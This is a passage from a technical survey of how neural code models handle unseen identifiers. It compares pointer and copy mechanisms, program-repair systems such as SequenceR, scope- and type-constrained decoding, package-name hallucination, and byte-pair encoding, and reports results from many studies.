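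These are net gains, because a pointer raises accuracy when it copies an OOV name correctly and lowers it when the model copies instead of choosing an ordinary value it would have got right. With random pointer weights, the losses outweighed the gains, and accuracy on JavaScript with a vocabulary of 1,000 values was 71.4%, compared with 71.7% without a pointer. Li and colleagues suspect that the random weights disturbed the gate, so that it sometimes chose the pointer when the right answer was in the vocabulary. The published totals don't separate correct copies from these losses, so the trained pointer may have recovered more than 19% of the OOV names and lost some accuracy on other values.

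A larger vocabulary helped much more than the pointer. Increasing the JavaScript vocabulary from 1,000 to 50,000 values raised the accuracy of the network without a pointer from 71.7% to 80.6%. Attention also helped more than the pointer in five of the six settings. With 50,000 values in Python, adding attention to a plain LSTM raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and adding the pointer raised it by another 0.3.

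Deep3, an older, non-neural model, still did better than the pointer network on JavaScript values, scoring 82.9% against 81.0%. On Python, the pointer network did better, with 70.1% against 69.2%. Veselin Raychev and colleagues presented Deep3 at the programming-languages conference SPLASH (2016). It learns a decision tree whose branches contain short programs. Each program moves through the syntax tree from the point of prediction and collects a few nearby values. Deep3 then predicts the value that most often followed that combination in the training files.

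Deep3 also had its own way of copying. Alongside the first program, it learns a second one that walks to an earlier value in the file. If that value is the correct answer in a training example, Deep3 records the answer as "equal to the value found there" instead of the name itself. It can then predict a name it never saw in training, such as a property that appeared in an earlier call to the same function. Both systems in the JavaScript comparison could therefore copy, so the result can't show how useful copying is.

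The absolute scores probably overestimate accuracy on new code, because a model can recall parts of test files that have near-copies in the training set. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, searched the same two collections for files with nearly the same names and literal values. Near-duplicates made up 20.7% of the JavaScript files and 6.6% of the Python files. With a random split of 60% for training and 40% for testing, about 24% of the JavaScript test files and 8% of the Python ones would have a near-copy in the training set. Allamanis found that duplicates sometimes inflated reported scores by as much as 100%.

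*A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* repeated the comparison using a Transformer with a soft switch, after removing duplicates and keeping each project's files on one side of the split. The gain from copying was much larger. The best model with a pointer reached 58.9% on Python values, against 50.4% for the best model that replaced rare names with UNK. The figures on JavaScript were 63.6% and 58.5%. This Transformer could look back over up to 500 nodes instead of 50, and its pointer could also copy names that were in the vocabulary. Either change could explain part of the larger gain, but they weren't tested separately.

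In the retest, the Transformer with a pointer had a mean reciprocal rank of 54.8% on Python with a vocabulary of one value, the smallest tested. The Transformer without a pointer needed a vocabulary of 100,000 values to reach 55.1%.

Replacing rare names with numbered stand-ins, such as VAR1 and VAR2, did slightly better still. This can also serve as a way of copying, because software can turn a predicted VAR2 back into the original name. The stand-ins beat the pointer in both languages with vocabularies of up to 10,000 values, but with 100,000 the pointer was ahead on Python and level on JavaScript. A pointer changes only the output, whereas the stand-ins also change the input. Combining the two methods brought no further improvement.

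### Repairing one line of Java

Chen and colleagues trained SequenceR on 35,578 one-line fixes from open-source projects, with the faulty line marked in each input. The training code contained 567,304 distinct tokens, but the vocabulary held only the 1,000 most common. The pointer had to copy all other names from the input.

The test set had 4,711 fixes from projects outside the training data. SequenceR generated up to 50 candidate lines for each bug, and in 950 cases (20.2%) one of them exactly matched the line the developer had written. Of these, 734 contained at least one token that the pointer had copied because it wasn't in the vocabulary. The other 216 used only the vocabulary's 1,000 common tokens. The longest correct line was 68 tokens with copying and 27 without.

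Most of the copying came from the faulty line itself. In 641 of the 950 correct fixes, every copied token was already in that line. One fix shortened a condition:

```java
// before
if (((t >= 0) && (t <= 1)) && (intersection != null))
// after
if (intersection != null)
```

The network removed two tests and kept the third. The name `intersection` was outside the vocabulary, so the pointer had to copy it. The repair itself was a deletion, which the pointer did not help choose.

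Ding and Devanbu (2020), in *Patching as Translation*, found the same pattern in about 60,000 one-line Java fixes. Many repairs change only a few tokens of the faulty line, often just one. This makes training progress look better than it is, because if a fix changes one token in a six-token line, a network that copies the faulty line unchanged still gets five tokens right. The faulty and repaired lines usually begin the same way, so the network has to recognise where to stop copying, and Ding and Devanbu found that models struggled with this.

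SequenceR did sometimes fetch a name from elsewhere. In 87 correct fixes it needed a token from the rest of the method, at a median distance of 9 tokens from the faulty line and never more than 122. In seven, it needed one from the rest of the class. One bug in Defects4J, a standard collection of reproducible Java bugs, shows how that works:

```java
// before
return getCumPct((Comparable<?>) v);
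// SequenceR's repair
return getPct(((Comparable<?>)(v)));
```

The method name `getPct` was in neither the vocabulary nor the buggy method, but the pointer could copy it from the signature of `getPct` elsewhere in the class. The repair has unnecessary parentheses but does the same thing as the developer's.

Chen and colleagues ran SequenceR on the 75 Defects4J bugs that developers had fixed by replacing a single line. It produced 2,321 candidate lines for 58 of the bugs, and 761 of the candidates compiled. Only 61 passed all the project's tests, for 19 different bugs. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 18 of the 61 candidates were equivalent to the developer's fix, correctly repairing 14 bugs. For the other five bugs, the tests were too weak to reject a wrong repair. For 12 of the 14 repaired bugs, the highest-ranked candidate that passed the tests was correct.

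Tools with hand-written repair rules did better on the same 75 bugs. Elixir fixed 22, CapGen 19 and SimFix 17, and they also had to find the faulty line, which SequenceR was given. When Chen and colleagues ran a separate program to locate the bugs, it found the faulty line for nine of the 14 that SequenceR had fixed. They present SequenceR's results as evidence that a network can learn repairs from examples without any rules. The comparison supports that claim more than it supports SequenceR as a practical replacement for the other tools.

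### How much of the repair gain came from copying

Chen and colleagues call the copy mechanism essential to SequenceR's performance. Their evidence is a sequence of four systems, each with something added:

| Input | Vocabulary | Pointer | Candidates per bug | Correct fixes, as reported | Mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty line only | 50,000 | No | 1 | 55 | not given |
| Faulty line only | 50,000 | No | 50 | 206 | not given |
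| Faulty line only | 1,000 | Yes | 50 | 826 | 738 |
| Line and surrounding class | 1,000 | Yes | 50 | 950 | 859 |

Copying may not account for all of the fourfold gain from 206 to 826, because the vocabulary also shrank from 50,000 tokens to 1,000, which could have helped on its own. The correct lines in the training set had a median length of six tokens, so the 35,578 examples contain roughly 200,000 output tokens. That is very little data for learning 50,000 separate outputs, most of them rare. Learning 1,000 outputs is much easier, and the pointer makes such a small vocabulary usable.

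Two experiments that would separate the effects are missing, one using a pointer with the 50,000-token vocabulary and one using the 1,000-token vocabulary without a pointer. The 216 correct fixes that used only common tokens give some idea of how the second would turn out. Without copying, and with nothing else changed, SequenceR would lose the other 734. That number doesn't measure what copying added over a sensible alternative, because nobody would choose a vocabulary of 1,000 without a pointer, and a larger one would contain some of the names in those 734 lines.

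The reported totals also benefit from luck. Chen and colleagues trained each version ten times from different random starting points and reported the run with the most correct fixes on the test set. The full system's mean was 859 fixes, or 18.2% of the bugs, compared with 20.2% for the reported run, and the standard deviation was 61. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or close to 950 fixes, which is about the reported total. Chen and colleagues selected the best run this way to choose a model for the Defects4J test, and they advise others to select it on separate validation data.

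The benefit of including the surrounding class depends less on whether best or mean results are compared. Including the class raised the best result from 826 correct fixes to 950 and the mean from 738 to 859, a gain of about 120 by either measure. Some smaller conclusions depend on using the best run. A vocabulary of 1,400 tokens appears worse than the chosen system's 1,000 when best runs are compared, with 907 correct fixes against 950, but its mean was slightly higher, at 868 against 859.

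Marking the faulty line mattered more than any of this. When Chen and colleagues removed only the two markers around it from the input, the mean fell from 859 to 331. The network could still copy every name it had copied before, but the input no longer showed which line to rewrite.

An earlier repair system by Michele Tufano and colleagues is a less useful comparison because it differed from SequenceR in more than copying. On the 1,116 test bugs in methods shorter than 100 tokens, SequenceR found 344 correct fixes and the earlier system found 157. The earlier system had no pointer and replaced rare names with placeholders, but it also had to write out the entire repaired method, while SequenceR wrote one line.

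Even with the pointer, 38% of SequenceR's candidates on the test set contained UNK, and the software discarded them. The developers' fixes in the training set never contained UNK, but the network could still produce it when the gate favoured the vocabulary even though the network was uncertain about it. Enlarging the vocabulary to 1,400 tokens only reduced the share to 37%, and cutting it to 700 raised it to 43%. A discarded candidate didn't necessarily prevent a fix, since another candidate for the same bug could be correct.

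*Structural Language Models of Code* (2019) reports an experiment that is easier to interpret, although it also changed two things at once. Its model fills in a missing expression in a Java method, and the test excludes cases where the whole expression appears elsewhere in the method. The model had a copy mechanism and a vocabulary of 1,000 name fragments. When the researchers removed the copy mechanism and enlarged the vocabulary to 25,000 fragments to compensate, exact matches fell from 18.0% to 10.7%. The model trained on 1.3 million examples, far more than SequenceR had for its 50,000-token vocabulary, so a shortage of examples is less likely to explain the fall.

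The same work shows how a baseline without a copy mechanism can distort comparisons between models. An earlier C# system, which represents programs as graphs, could copy names from the surrounding code, but the plain encoder-decoder that its designers compared it with could not. In the 2019 work, an encoder-decoder with a copy mechanism got 26.4% of the C# expressions exactly right, compared with 15.2% for the graph system.

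The Java model still had trouble choosing the right name, even with copying. When it got an expression's structure right but its text wrong, the mistake was a single identifier or literal value 74% of the time, such as `thisValue` where the programmer had written `thatValue`.

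## Pointing at names the program has declared

The copy mechanisms described so far can point at any earlier token within reach, whether or not it makes sense at that point in the program. A programmer chooses from a different list, which holds only the names that are legal there. Take this Python file, whose last line is unfinished:

```python
def load(path):
    raw = open(path).read()
    return raw

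def save(data):
    print(
```

An ordinary pointer can copy `path` or `raw` because both appear earlier. But they exist only inside `load`, so `save` would fail if it used them. `data` is legal, and so are built-in functions such as `len`, which appears nowhere in the file. If the line continued with `data.`, the legal names would be the members of `data`'s type, such as the method `upper` for a string. Restricting a pointer over the input to legal names requires a list from a parser, a type checker or a database.

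### Pointing only at identifiers

Bhoopchand, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Python Code Suggestion with a Sparse Pointer Network*, used Python's syntax tree to find where a program introduces a variable, argument, attribute, function or class. Their pointer attends only to the 20 most recent of these places. It can still reach a class declared hundreds of lines earlier, which a window of the last 20 or 50 tokens would miss. A learned controller acts as the gate, dividing the probability between this pointer and an ordinary LSTM.

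The sparse pointer predicts vocabulary tokens instead of copying text. Each of its 20 entries stores the index of a token, and the attention weights become probabilities for those tokens. This works because Bhoopchand and colleagues first replaced every name defined in a file with a label for its kind and a random number. The replacement removes most of the out-of-vocabulary problem, and the pointer then has to pick the right name.

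They collected 41 million lines of Python from 949 GitHub projects and tested on projects that were not in the training data:

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, identifiers | Identifier among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 57.9% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| LSTM, attention over 20 tokens | 61.3% | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| LSTM, attention over 50 tokens | 63.2% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Sparse pointer, 20 identifiers | 63.0% | 27.3% | 43.6% |

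Bhoopchand and colleagues report that identifier accuracy rose thirteenfold, from 2.1% to 27.3%. Most of the gain came from attention, since plain attention over 50 tokens did slightly better than the sparse pointer on the first guess. The sparse pointer did better on the top five guesses, and in one example it was the only model to make a good suggestion for a class attribute declared 67 tokens earlier.

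The published formula may have made the pointer less effective. It passes the attention weights, which already add up to 1, through a second softmax. Even if the pointer puts all its attention on one of 20 different names, that name gets a probability of only e / (e + 19), or about 12.5%.

The pointer's list also includes names that are out of scope. In another example, `base_path` is both a function's argument and a member of a class, and only the member is legal at the point of prediction. The model picked the member, but it had to learn this because the design does not remove the argument from the list.

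### Finding and repairing a misused variable

Sometimes a programmer writes one legal variable where another was needed, often after copying a line and forgetting to change a name:

```python
result.objects.append(object_name)
result.subjects.append(object_name)
```

The second line should append `subject_name`, which the function defines a few lines earlier. Both the wrong name and the correct one are already in the program, so a network can describe the whole repair with two positions. Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019) built such a network in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*. An LSTM reads the function, then two softmaxes over its tokens select the positions. One points to the faulty variable, or to an extra position that means "no bug". The other points to any occurrence of the variable that should replace it.

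An earlier method hid one variable at a time, had a network predict which variable belonged there, and flagged a possible bug if the prediction differed from the original. During training, the hidden spot was the only place that could contain a mistake. In use, the network has to make a prediction for every variable in the function, and for most of them the bug is elsewhere in the visible code. Vasic and colleagues found that adding a bug elsewhere lowered the accuracy of such predictions from 80.8% to 76.2%.

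The two-pointer network was trained on Python functions, half of them correct and half with a randomly chosen wrong variable. On test functions made the same way, it recognised 84.5% of the correct ones and both located and repaired 65.7% of the bugs. The one-at-a-time method located and repaired 55.8% of the bugs at its most permissive setting, where it reported bugs in more than half of the correct functions. At a setting where it recognised 81.1% of the correct functions, it repaired 39.7% of the bugs.

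The results on real code were much weaker. Vasic and colleagues collected 4,592 changes from a company's development history that each replaced a single variable, and the network located and repaired 727 of them (15.8%). It also flagged 32.7% of 41,672 other functions from the same files, which the researchers treated as correct, so it raised about 19 false alarms for every correct repair. Some of the 4,592 changes may have been ordinary edits rather than bug fixes. Even so, a randomly substituted variable is evidently much easier to spot than one that a programmer overlooked.

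### Columns of a database

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question such as "How old is each singer?" into a database query. It chooses column names from the schema, the database's list of tables and columns. A column pointer therefore has one entry per column instead of one per input token. If the table `singer` has the columns `name`, `country` and `age`, the pointer has three entries, and the network scores them as it would score input positions. A nonexistent column has no entry, so the pointer can't select it. The network still has to infer from the question that `age` is the right column.

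In *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model without such a list could write any identifier in the column position, and all 90 of its test queries named a column that didn't exist.

A list of every column in the database would still allow a column from the wrong table. Narrowing the list to one table is awkward because SQL queries name the columns before the table. In one example, Zhang and colleagues fix `FROM singer` in advance, so that only the columns of `singer` remain.

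### Following a reference

Sometimes the program contains the text a model needs, but only under another name. Szalay, Kovács and colleagues met this problem when they were training networks to turn assembly, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces, back into C. A C `switch` statement runs a different block of code for each value of a variable. The compiler separates the values from the blocks and links them by labels, as in this simplified example:

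```
if x is 87, jump to .L2
if x is -62, jump to .L6
.L6: block A
.L2: block B
```

The C version lists block A under `case -62` and block B under `case 87`. To write the first case, the network has to read the label `.L6` on block A, find where else `.L6` occurs, and copy the number beside it. A pointer that picks the best match for `.L6` would find the label instead of the number.

*Neural Architectures for Resolving References in Program Code* (2026) reduces the problem to a lookup exercise. The input `a 1 b 2 c 3` pairs each letter with a key, the queries `1 3 2` follow, and the correct output is `a c b`. The paper's new network first classifies each input token as data, key, query or irrelevant. It then computes two tables of weights, one linking queries to keys and the other linking keys to data. Multiplying the tables gives direct links from queries to data. At each output step, the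 decoder puts its pointing weight on the next query, and the combined table moves that weight to the matching letter.

Szalay and colleagues trained the networks on random examples and counted an output as correct only if every token was right. With 10 pairs, a recurrent network with attention and a Transformer solved no examples. CopyNet, which merges copying and generating in one softmax, solved 99.97% of the examples with 10 pairs but none with 20. The new network solved 99.99% of the examples with 20 pairs and all of them with 40. With 100 pairs, it got 99.96% of individual tokens right.

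In an easier version, the query gives positions in the list directly. CopyNet solved every example with 10 items, but with 20 its best run got 94% of the tokens right and solved no complete example. Other runs got only about 25% of the tokens right, so unstable training explains part of the failure. A second new network, built for this version, solved 99.9% of examples with 100 items. The Transformer's score of zero came from a network trained on this exercise, so it doesn't apply to large language models with far more training.

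Szalay and colleagues also added the lookup network to their decompiler, which already had a copy mechanism. The decompiler then decompiled 91.80% of `switch` programs correctly, up from 85.74%, which is 42% fewer errors. The network follows only one link, but a variable that refers to a second variable holding a constant would need two.

### Names that do not exist

Current models build names from subword units, so they can write a plausible name for something that doesn't exist. The best-measured examples are package names. A package is a library that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model regularly invents the same package name, an attacker can register a malicious package under that name, which is called slopsquatting.

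Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer group, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among the leading ones.

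These rates depend heavily on what counts as invented. In Python, a package's name in an import statement can differ from the name used to install it, so earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many correct imports as inventions. Fixing this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a much higher average of 24.7% for a different set of eight models. The figure would have been 32.3% without a correction for standard library modules, which need no installation.

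All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one character away from a real package's name. Attackers have been slow to use such names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

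Models also invent functions and other parts of a library, often by borrowing from a similar one. TileLang, a language for GPU code, calls a block of data `T.Tensor`, but Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote `T.Buffer`, the name in a related language, in every sample. They argue that better models may keep making this kind of mistake because the wrong name is fluent and has a high probability.

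### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding changes how the software picks the next token but leaves the network unchanged. The software accepts a token only if the resulting text could still become something valid.

Package names suit this method because a registry's list is finite. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compiles the list into an automaton, a lookup structure for finding which characters can come next. A model asked to install Protocol Buffers may start writing `google-protobuf`, which isn't on the list. The software gives zero probability to any token that can't continue a listed name, and it allows a space or line break only after a complete name. PyPI has more than 700,000 packages, so the software builds the automaton once and reuses it. The rate of invented packages fell to zero for all five models tested, and each answer took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer.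 The check applies only to installation commands, so a model can still import a nonexistent package in its code.

The list of variable names a model may use has to change as the program grows. *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (2023) describes an early system that used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to steer a model towards identifiers of the right type. Zhang and colleagues' system adds each newly declared name to a list of those in scope and rebuilds the set of allowed tokens before the next reference. If a program has declared `A_shared`, `B_shared` and `C_local`, the model can write only those names as inputs to a matrix multiplication.

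Zhang and colleagues also prove that no finite set of lists prepared in advance could do this. Suppose a designer prepares 1,000 lists of allowed names. Programs can declare more than 1,000 different sets of names, so two of those sets must share a list. For at least one of the two programs, that list will either allow a name that program hasn't declared or forbid a name it has.

The system removed every undeclared reference in tests on TileLang, SQL and P4, a language for network equipment. In SQL, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%. Text generation was 17.3% slower on average than without constraints.

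Types narrow the choice further. Mündler, He and colleagues built a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). In one example, CodeLlama 34B has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. Without type checking, it went on to write `parseInt(num, 10)`, which has valid syntax but doesn't compile. The checker searches for chains of operations that lead from a number to a string, finds `num.toString()`, and lets the model continue that way.

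The evaluation covered six open models and two collections of short programming tasks. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, type checking cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on one collection and 56.0% on the other. A perfect syntax check would have cut it by 9.0% and 4.8%. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average. Qwen2.5 32B's pass rate, for example, rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on the first collection. Median generation time rose by 39% and 52%.

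Mündler and colleagues first generated programs without the checker, kept those that compiled, and regenerated the others with the checker on. A program that doesn't compile passes no tests, so this procedure could only improve the results.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program, with the same six models. The models passed more tests without the checker in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the first collection without the checker and 72.3% with it.

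The checker did worse because it covers only part of TypeScript. Without it, one small model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them. Many TypeScript programs call a function and define it further down, which the checker doesn't support. One unconstrained program called `isPalindrome` this way. With the checker on, the model got as far as `is` and then had to finish with a name that already existed, so it wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

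A checker that covers a whole language can help. Biagiola and colleagues tested this on TOML, a simple configuration file format, and found that complete syntax checking improved results by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Removing features from the checker lowered results by as much as 97%. Covering a full programming language takes far more work. The TypeScript compiler has about 427,000 lines of code, compared with about 11,000 in Mündler and colleagues' checker. *Generative Compilation* (2026) puts the compiler-related part of Rust's code at more than 600,000 lines, and gives this as the reason existing constrained systems cover only syntax or a limited part of a language's types.

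### What each method guarantees

| Method | Where a name can come from | Mistakes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer only | Any position in the input | A name that is out of scope, or the wrong name |
| Copy mechanism with a subword vocabulary | The input, or any spelling | All of the above, and invented names |
| List of names in scope | Declarations so far | The wrong name in scope |
| Type checking | Names and expressions of a suitable type | The wrong name of the right type |
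| Package registry | Registered packages | An unsuitable or malicious package |

The last three guarantees hold only if the list is accurate and the software applies it wherever a name can appear. An incomplete list also introduces errors, as with `isNaN`.

Removing illegal names can turn a mistake the compiler would catch into one it misses. In the earlier Java fragment, the correct argument to `restart` was `nonMasterNode`. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to `clusterNode`, which doesn't exist, 0.3 to `masterNode` and 0.1 to `nonMasterNode`. Restricting the model to names in scope removes `clusterNode`, and rescaling the rest raises `masterNode` to 0.75. The program then compiles with the wrong argument, whereas the compiler would probably have rejected `clusterNode`.

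Package lists have the same limit. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) counts a package as valid if it exists, but notes that it may still be wrong for the task. Once an attacker registers a name that a model invented, an up-to-date copy of the registry includes it. A hand-checked list of approved packages avoids this, but someone has to maintain it.

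Even a correct list usually leaves several candidates. Vasic and colleagues' Python functions had an average of 9.3 possible variables for each use. A collection of C# programs had an average of 3.8, counting only variables of a suitable type. On the C# programs, Vasic and colleagues' pointer network chose the right variable 62.3% of the time when given the position to fill.

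## Spelling unseen names from subword units

Pointers and lists of declared names can only supply names that someone has already written. Most code models now build names from subword units instead. The usual method of choosing the units is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split rare words for a translation network.

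### How byte-pair encoding works

BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often. Take a tiny training text in which `Node` occurs five times, `Master` three times and `none` twice. The program splits each word into characters and adds an end mark, shown here as `·`, to record where the word stops:

```
N o d e ·        5 times
M a s t e r ·    3 times
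n o n e ·        2 times
```

It then counts the pairs. An `e` followed by the end mark occurs seven times, more than any other pair, so the program joins them into a new unit, `e·`, and counts again. Three pairs now tie at five, and the program takes the one that comes first in the list.

| Merge | Units joined | New unit | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `e` and `·` | `e·` | 7 |
| 2 | `N` and `o` | `No` | 5 |
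| 3 | `No` and `d` | `Nod` | 5 |
| 4 | `Nod` and `e·` | `Node·` | 5 |
| 5 to 9 | `M` and `a`, then `s`, `t`, `e` and `r` | `Master` | 3 |
| 10 | `Master` and `·` | `Master·` | 3 |
| 11 | `n` and `o` | `no` | 2 |
| 12 | `no` and `n` | `non` | 2 |

The designer chooses the number of merges, which sets the size of the vocabulary. Here, 11 starting symbols and 12 merges give 23 units.

To split a new name, the program breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. The training text doesn't contain `nonMasterNode`, but the merges reduce it to three units:

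```
non  Master  Node·
```

With only the first nine merges, the name would have five units, because `non` would still be three separate letters.

A name is never OOV if the vocabulary contains all of its characters. In the toy example, `tree` becomes `t`, `r`, `e` and `e·`, but `Tree` can't be represented because the training text has no capital T. Real training text has every common letter but may lack other characters, such as some Chinese ones. Byte-level BPE avoids this problem by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store all text.

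Sennrich and colleagues also noticed that every `safeguar` in their training text had become part of `safeguard`, so the shorter unit would never appear on its own in a network's training data. A program can avoid such unseen units by undoing merges until it reaches units in the network's vocabulary.

BPE chooses subword units by frequency, so they don't always match words. Karampatsis and colleagues looked at how it split Java names. With 1,000 merges, it split `DefaultMutableTreeNode` into `Default`, `M`, `ut`, `able`, `Tre`, `e` and `Node`. With 5,000, it split the name into `Default`, `Mutable` and `TreeNode`.

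### A Java model with no unknown words

The same researchers built what they believed to be the first BPE language model for code. They trained it on up to 13,362 Java projects and learned the merges from another 1,000. BPE cut the vocabulary from 11.6 million distinct words to about 10,000 units, but made the text 37% longer because many names took several units. Splitting names at capital letters and underscores instead made the text 57% longer and still left 1.27 million distinct words.

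The network was a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. When trained on all the projects, it scored a mean reciprocal rank of 68.9% on unfamiliar projects with 2,000 merges, 69.9% with 5,000 and 70.8% with 10,000. When it was trained on only 107 projects, its scores with the three vocabularies were within one percentage point of each other.

A completion tool has to suggest whole names, so it must assemble them from subword units. The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives `data` a probability of 0.5 as the first unit and `non` 0.4. After `data`, the most probable next unit is `Node·` at 0.4, so `dataNode` has a probability of 0.20. After `non`, the network gives `Master` 0.9 and then `Node·` 0.9, so `nonMasterNode` has a probability of 0.324. A tool that took the most probable unit at each step would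 write `dataNode`, even though `nonMasterNode` is more probable.

Karampatsis and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several unfinished names and extends the most probable ones. Adding a unit can't raise a name's probability, so the search can stop once it has ten finished names that are all more probable than any unfinished one.

They also added a cache that stores each identifier with the five tokens before it. If the same five tokens appear again, the software retrieves the identifiers that followed them, usually one or two, and the network scores them. The final suggestions give these scores a weight of 0.3 and the ordinary beam search a weight of 0.7. In effect, the cache is a simple copy mechanism with a fixed gate and an exact text match in place of a learned pointer.

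The table gives results for Java when each model could learn from test files after predicting them. The networks learned by taking one training step on each stretch of code. The counting model is Hellendoorn and Devanbu's, which has a cache. The plain subword network has a state of 512 numbers, and the larger one has 2,048.

| Model | Training projects | Mean reciprocal rank, all tokens | Identifier right on first guess | Identifier in top ten |
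|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with whole-word vocabulary | 107 | 71.0% | 31.0% | 49.9% |
| Network with names split at capitals and underscores | 107 | 64.1% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Counting model with cache | 107 | 74.6% | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Subword network | 107 | 77.0% | 45.5% | 67.4% |
| Subword network with cache | 107 | 77.4% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| Counting model with cache | 13,362 | 75.0% | 52.2% | 72.4% |
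| Subword network | 13,362 | 79.9% | 51.4% | 74.1% |
| Subword network with cache | 13,362 | 80.3% | 55.7% | 74.3% |
| Larger subword network | 13,362 | 82.4% | 57.5% | 72.2% |
| Larger subword network with cache | 13,362 | 83.3% | 60.7% | 73.8% |

Karampatsis and colleagues found that subword units raised first-guess accuracy on identifiers from 31.0% with a whole-word vocabulary to 45.5%. They didn't score out-of-vocabulary identifiers separately, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from those names. The advantage was much smaller when the networks couldn't learn from the test project, with a mean reciprocal rank over all tokens of 63.8% for subword units and 62.3% for whole words.

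The counting model can only suggest names it has seen, yet it matched or beat the plain subword network on first guesses for identifiers. The larger subword network did better than both. The counting model needed 50 to 60 gigabytes of memory when trained on all the projects, while the plain subword network needed less than half a gigabyte to make suggestions. In C, the counting model scored slightly higher than the larger network over all tokens, 84.3% against 83.2%, possibly because the C collection contained many duplicates.

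### Whether spelling makes copying unnecessary

These results suggest an argument for dropping copy mechanisms altogether. Designers added them so that networks could output OOV names, but a network with subword units can spell any name without copying.

Li and colleagues' completion network and SequenceR both used pointers to output out-of-vocabulary names. Subword units work better in one important case, the first use of a name. When a programmer types `String nonMasterNode =`, there is no earlier `nonMasterNode` to copy, but a subword model can still write it, perhaps with help from a `masterNode` on the line above.

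Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code*, also object to pointers because a network that reads an unknown name as UNK learns nothing about that name, even if it can copy it. A subword network reads `Master` in both `masterNode` and `nonMasterNode`, so what it has learned about one name can help it predict the code that follows the other.

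Aye and Kaiser (2020), in *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE*, found that splitting input names into subword units helps even if the network still outputs whole words. On Dart code from GitHub, this raised first-guess accuracy from 66.9% to 69.5%.

Their Dart data also makes it possible to estimate how often each method could help. They counted keywords, identifiers and literal values, using a vocabulary of the 100,000 most frequent tokens and a window of the previous 100 tokens. The shares work out as follows:

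| Next token | Among the previous 100 tokens | Not among them |
|---|---|---|
| In the vocabulary | 56.5% | 30.5% |
| Outside the vocabulary | 3.3% | 9.7% |

A pointer over this window would make only 3.3% of tokens newly available. Subword units would cover those tokens and the 9.7% that are OOV and missing from the window, including first uses, which gives them much wider coverage.

But the argument assumes that a copy mechanism only adds missing names, and 56.5% of the tokens were repeats of words already in the vocabulary. Many were keywords, where repetition is a weak clue, but an earlier appearance of a variable name is good evidence that it will appear again. In the earlier fragment that ends in `restart(`, a subword model can spell both `masterNode` and `nonMasterNode`, but it must still predict which one the programmer means to restart.

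The cache results are the clearest evidence that copying helps with this choice. The subword network could already spell every name in the cache, but adding the cache still raised first-guess accuracy on identifiers from 51.4% to 55.7% for the network trained on all the projects. The correct name was in the top ten guesses about as often as before (74.3%, up from 74.1%), so the cache helped mostly by moving names already on the list to the top.

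Earlier experiments also suggest that copying helps models that can build names from smaller pieces. Ling and colleagues' network could write any name character by character, but its accuracy on Django fell by a third when they removed its pointers. In *Structural Language Models of Code*, replacing the copy mechanism with a much larger vocabulary of name fragments sharply reduced exact matches, although those fragments didn't come from BPE and couldn't spell every name.

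Copying can also introduce errors. Aye and Kaiser trained a small network alongside their language model to estimate the probability that the next token repeats one of the previous 100, then used that estimate to shift probability towards or away from those tokens. They estimate that this made a correct OOV name available for 3.0% of tokens, but wrongly took probability from an ordinary vocabulary word for 2.9%. The second figure is probably too low, because their calculation treats precision, the share of predicted repeats that were real, as if it gave the error rate on tokens that weren't repeats. The published precision and recall imply about 4.3%.

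### What spelling costs

Subword units can spell any name, but a network may still misspell it. Sennrich and colleagues compared subword networks with one that looked up unknown words in a bilingual dictionary and copied them unchanged if it found no entry. They used F1 to score the translation of words that never appeared in training. F1 combines precision, the share of the network's words that were right, with recall, the share of the needed words that it produced.

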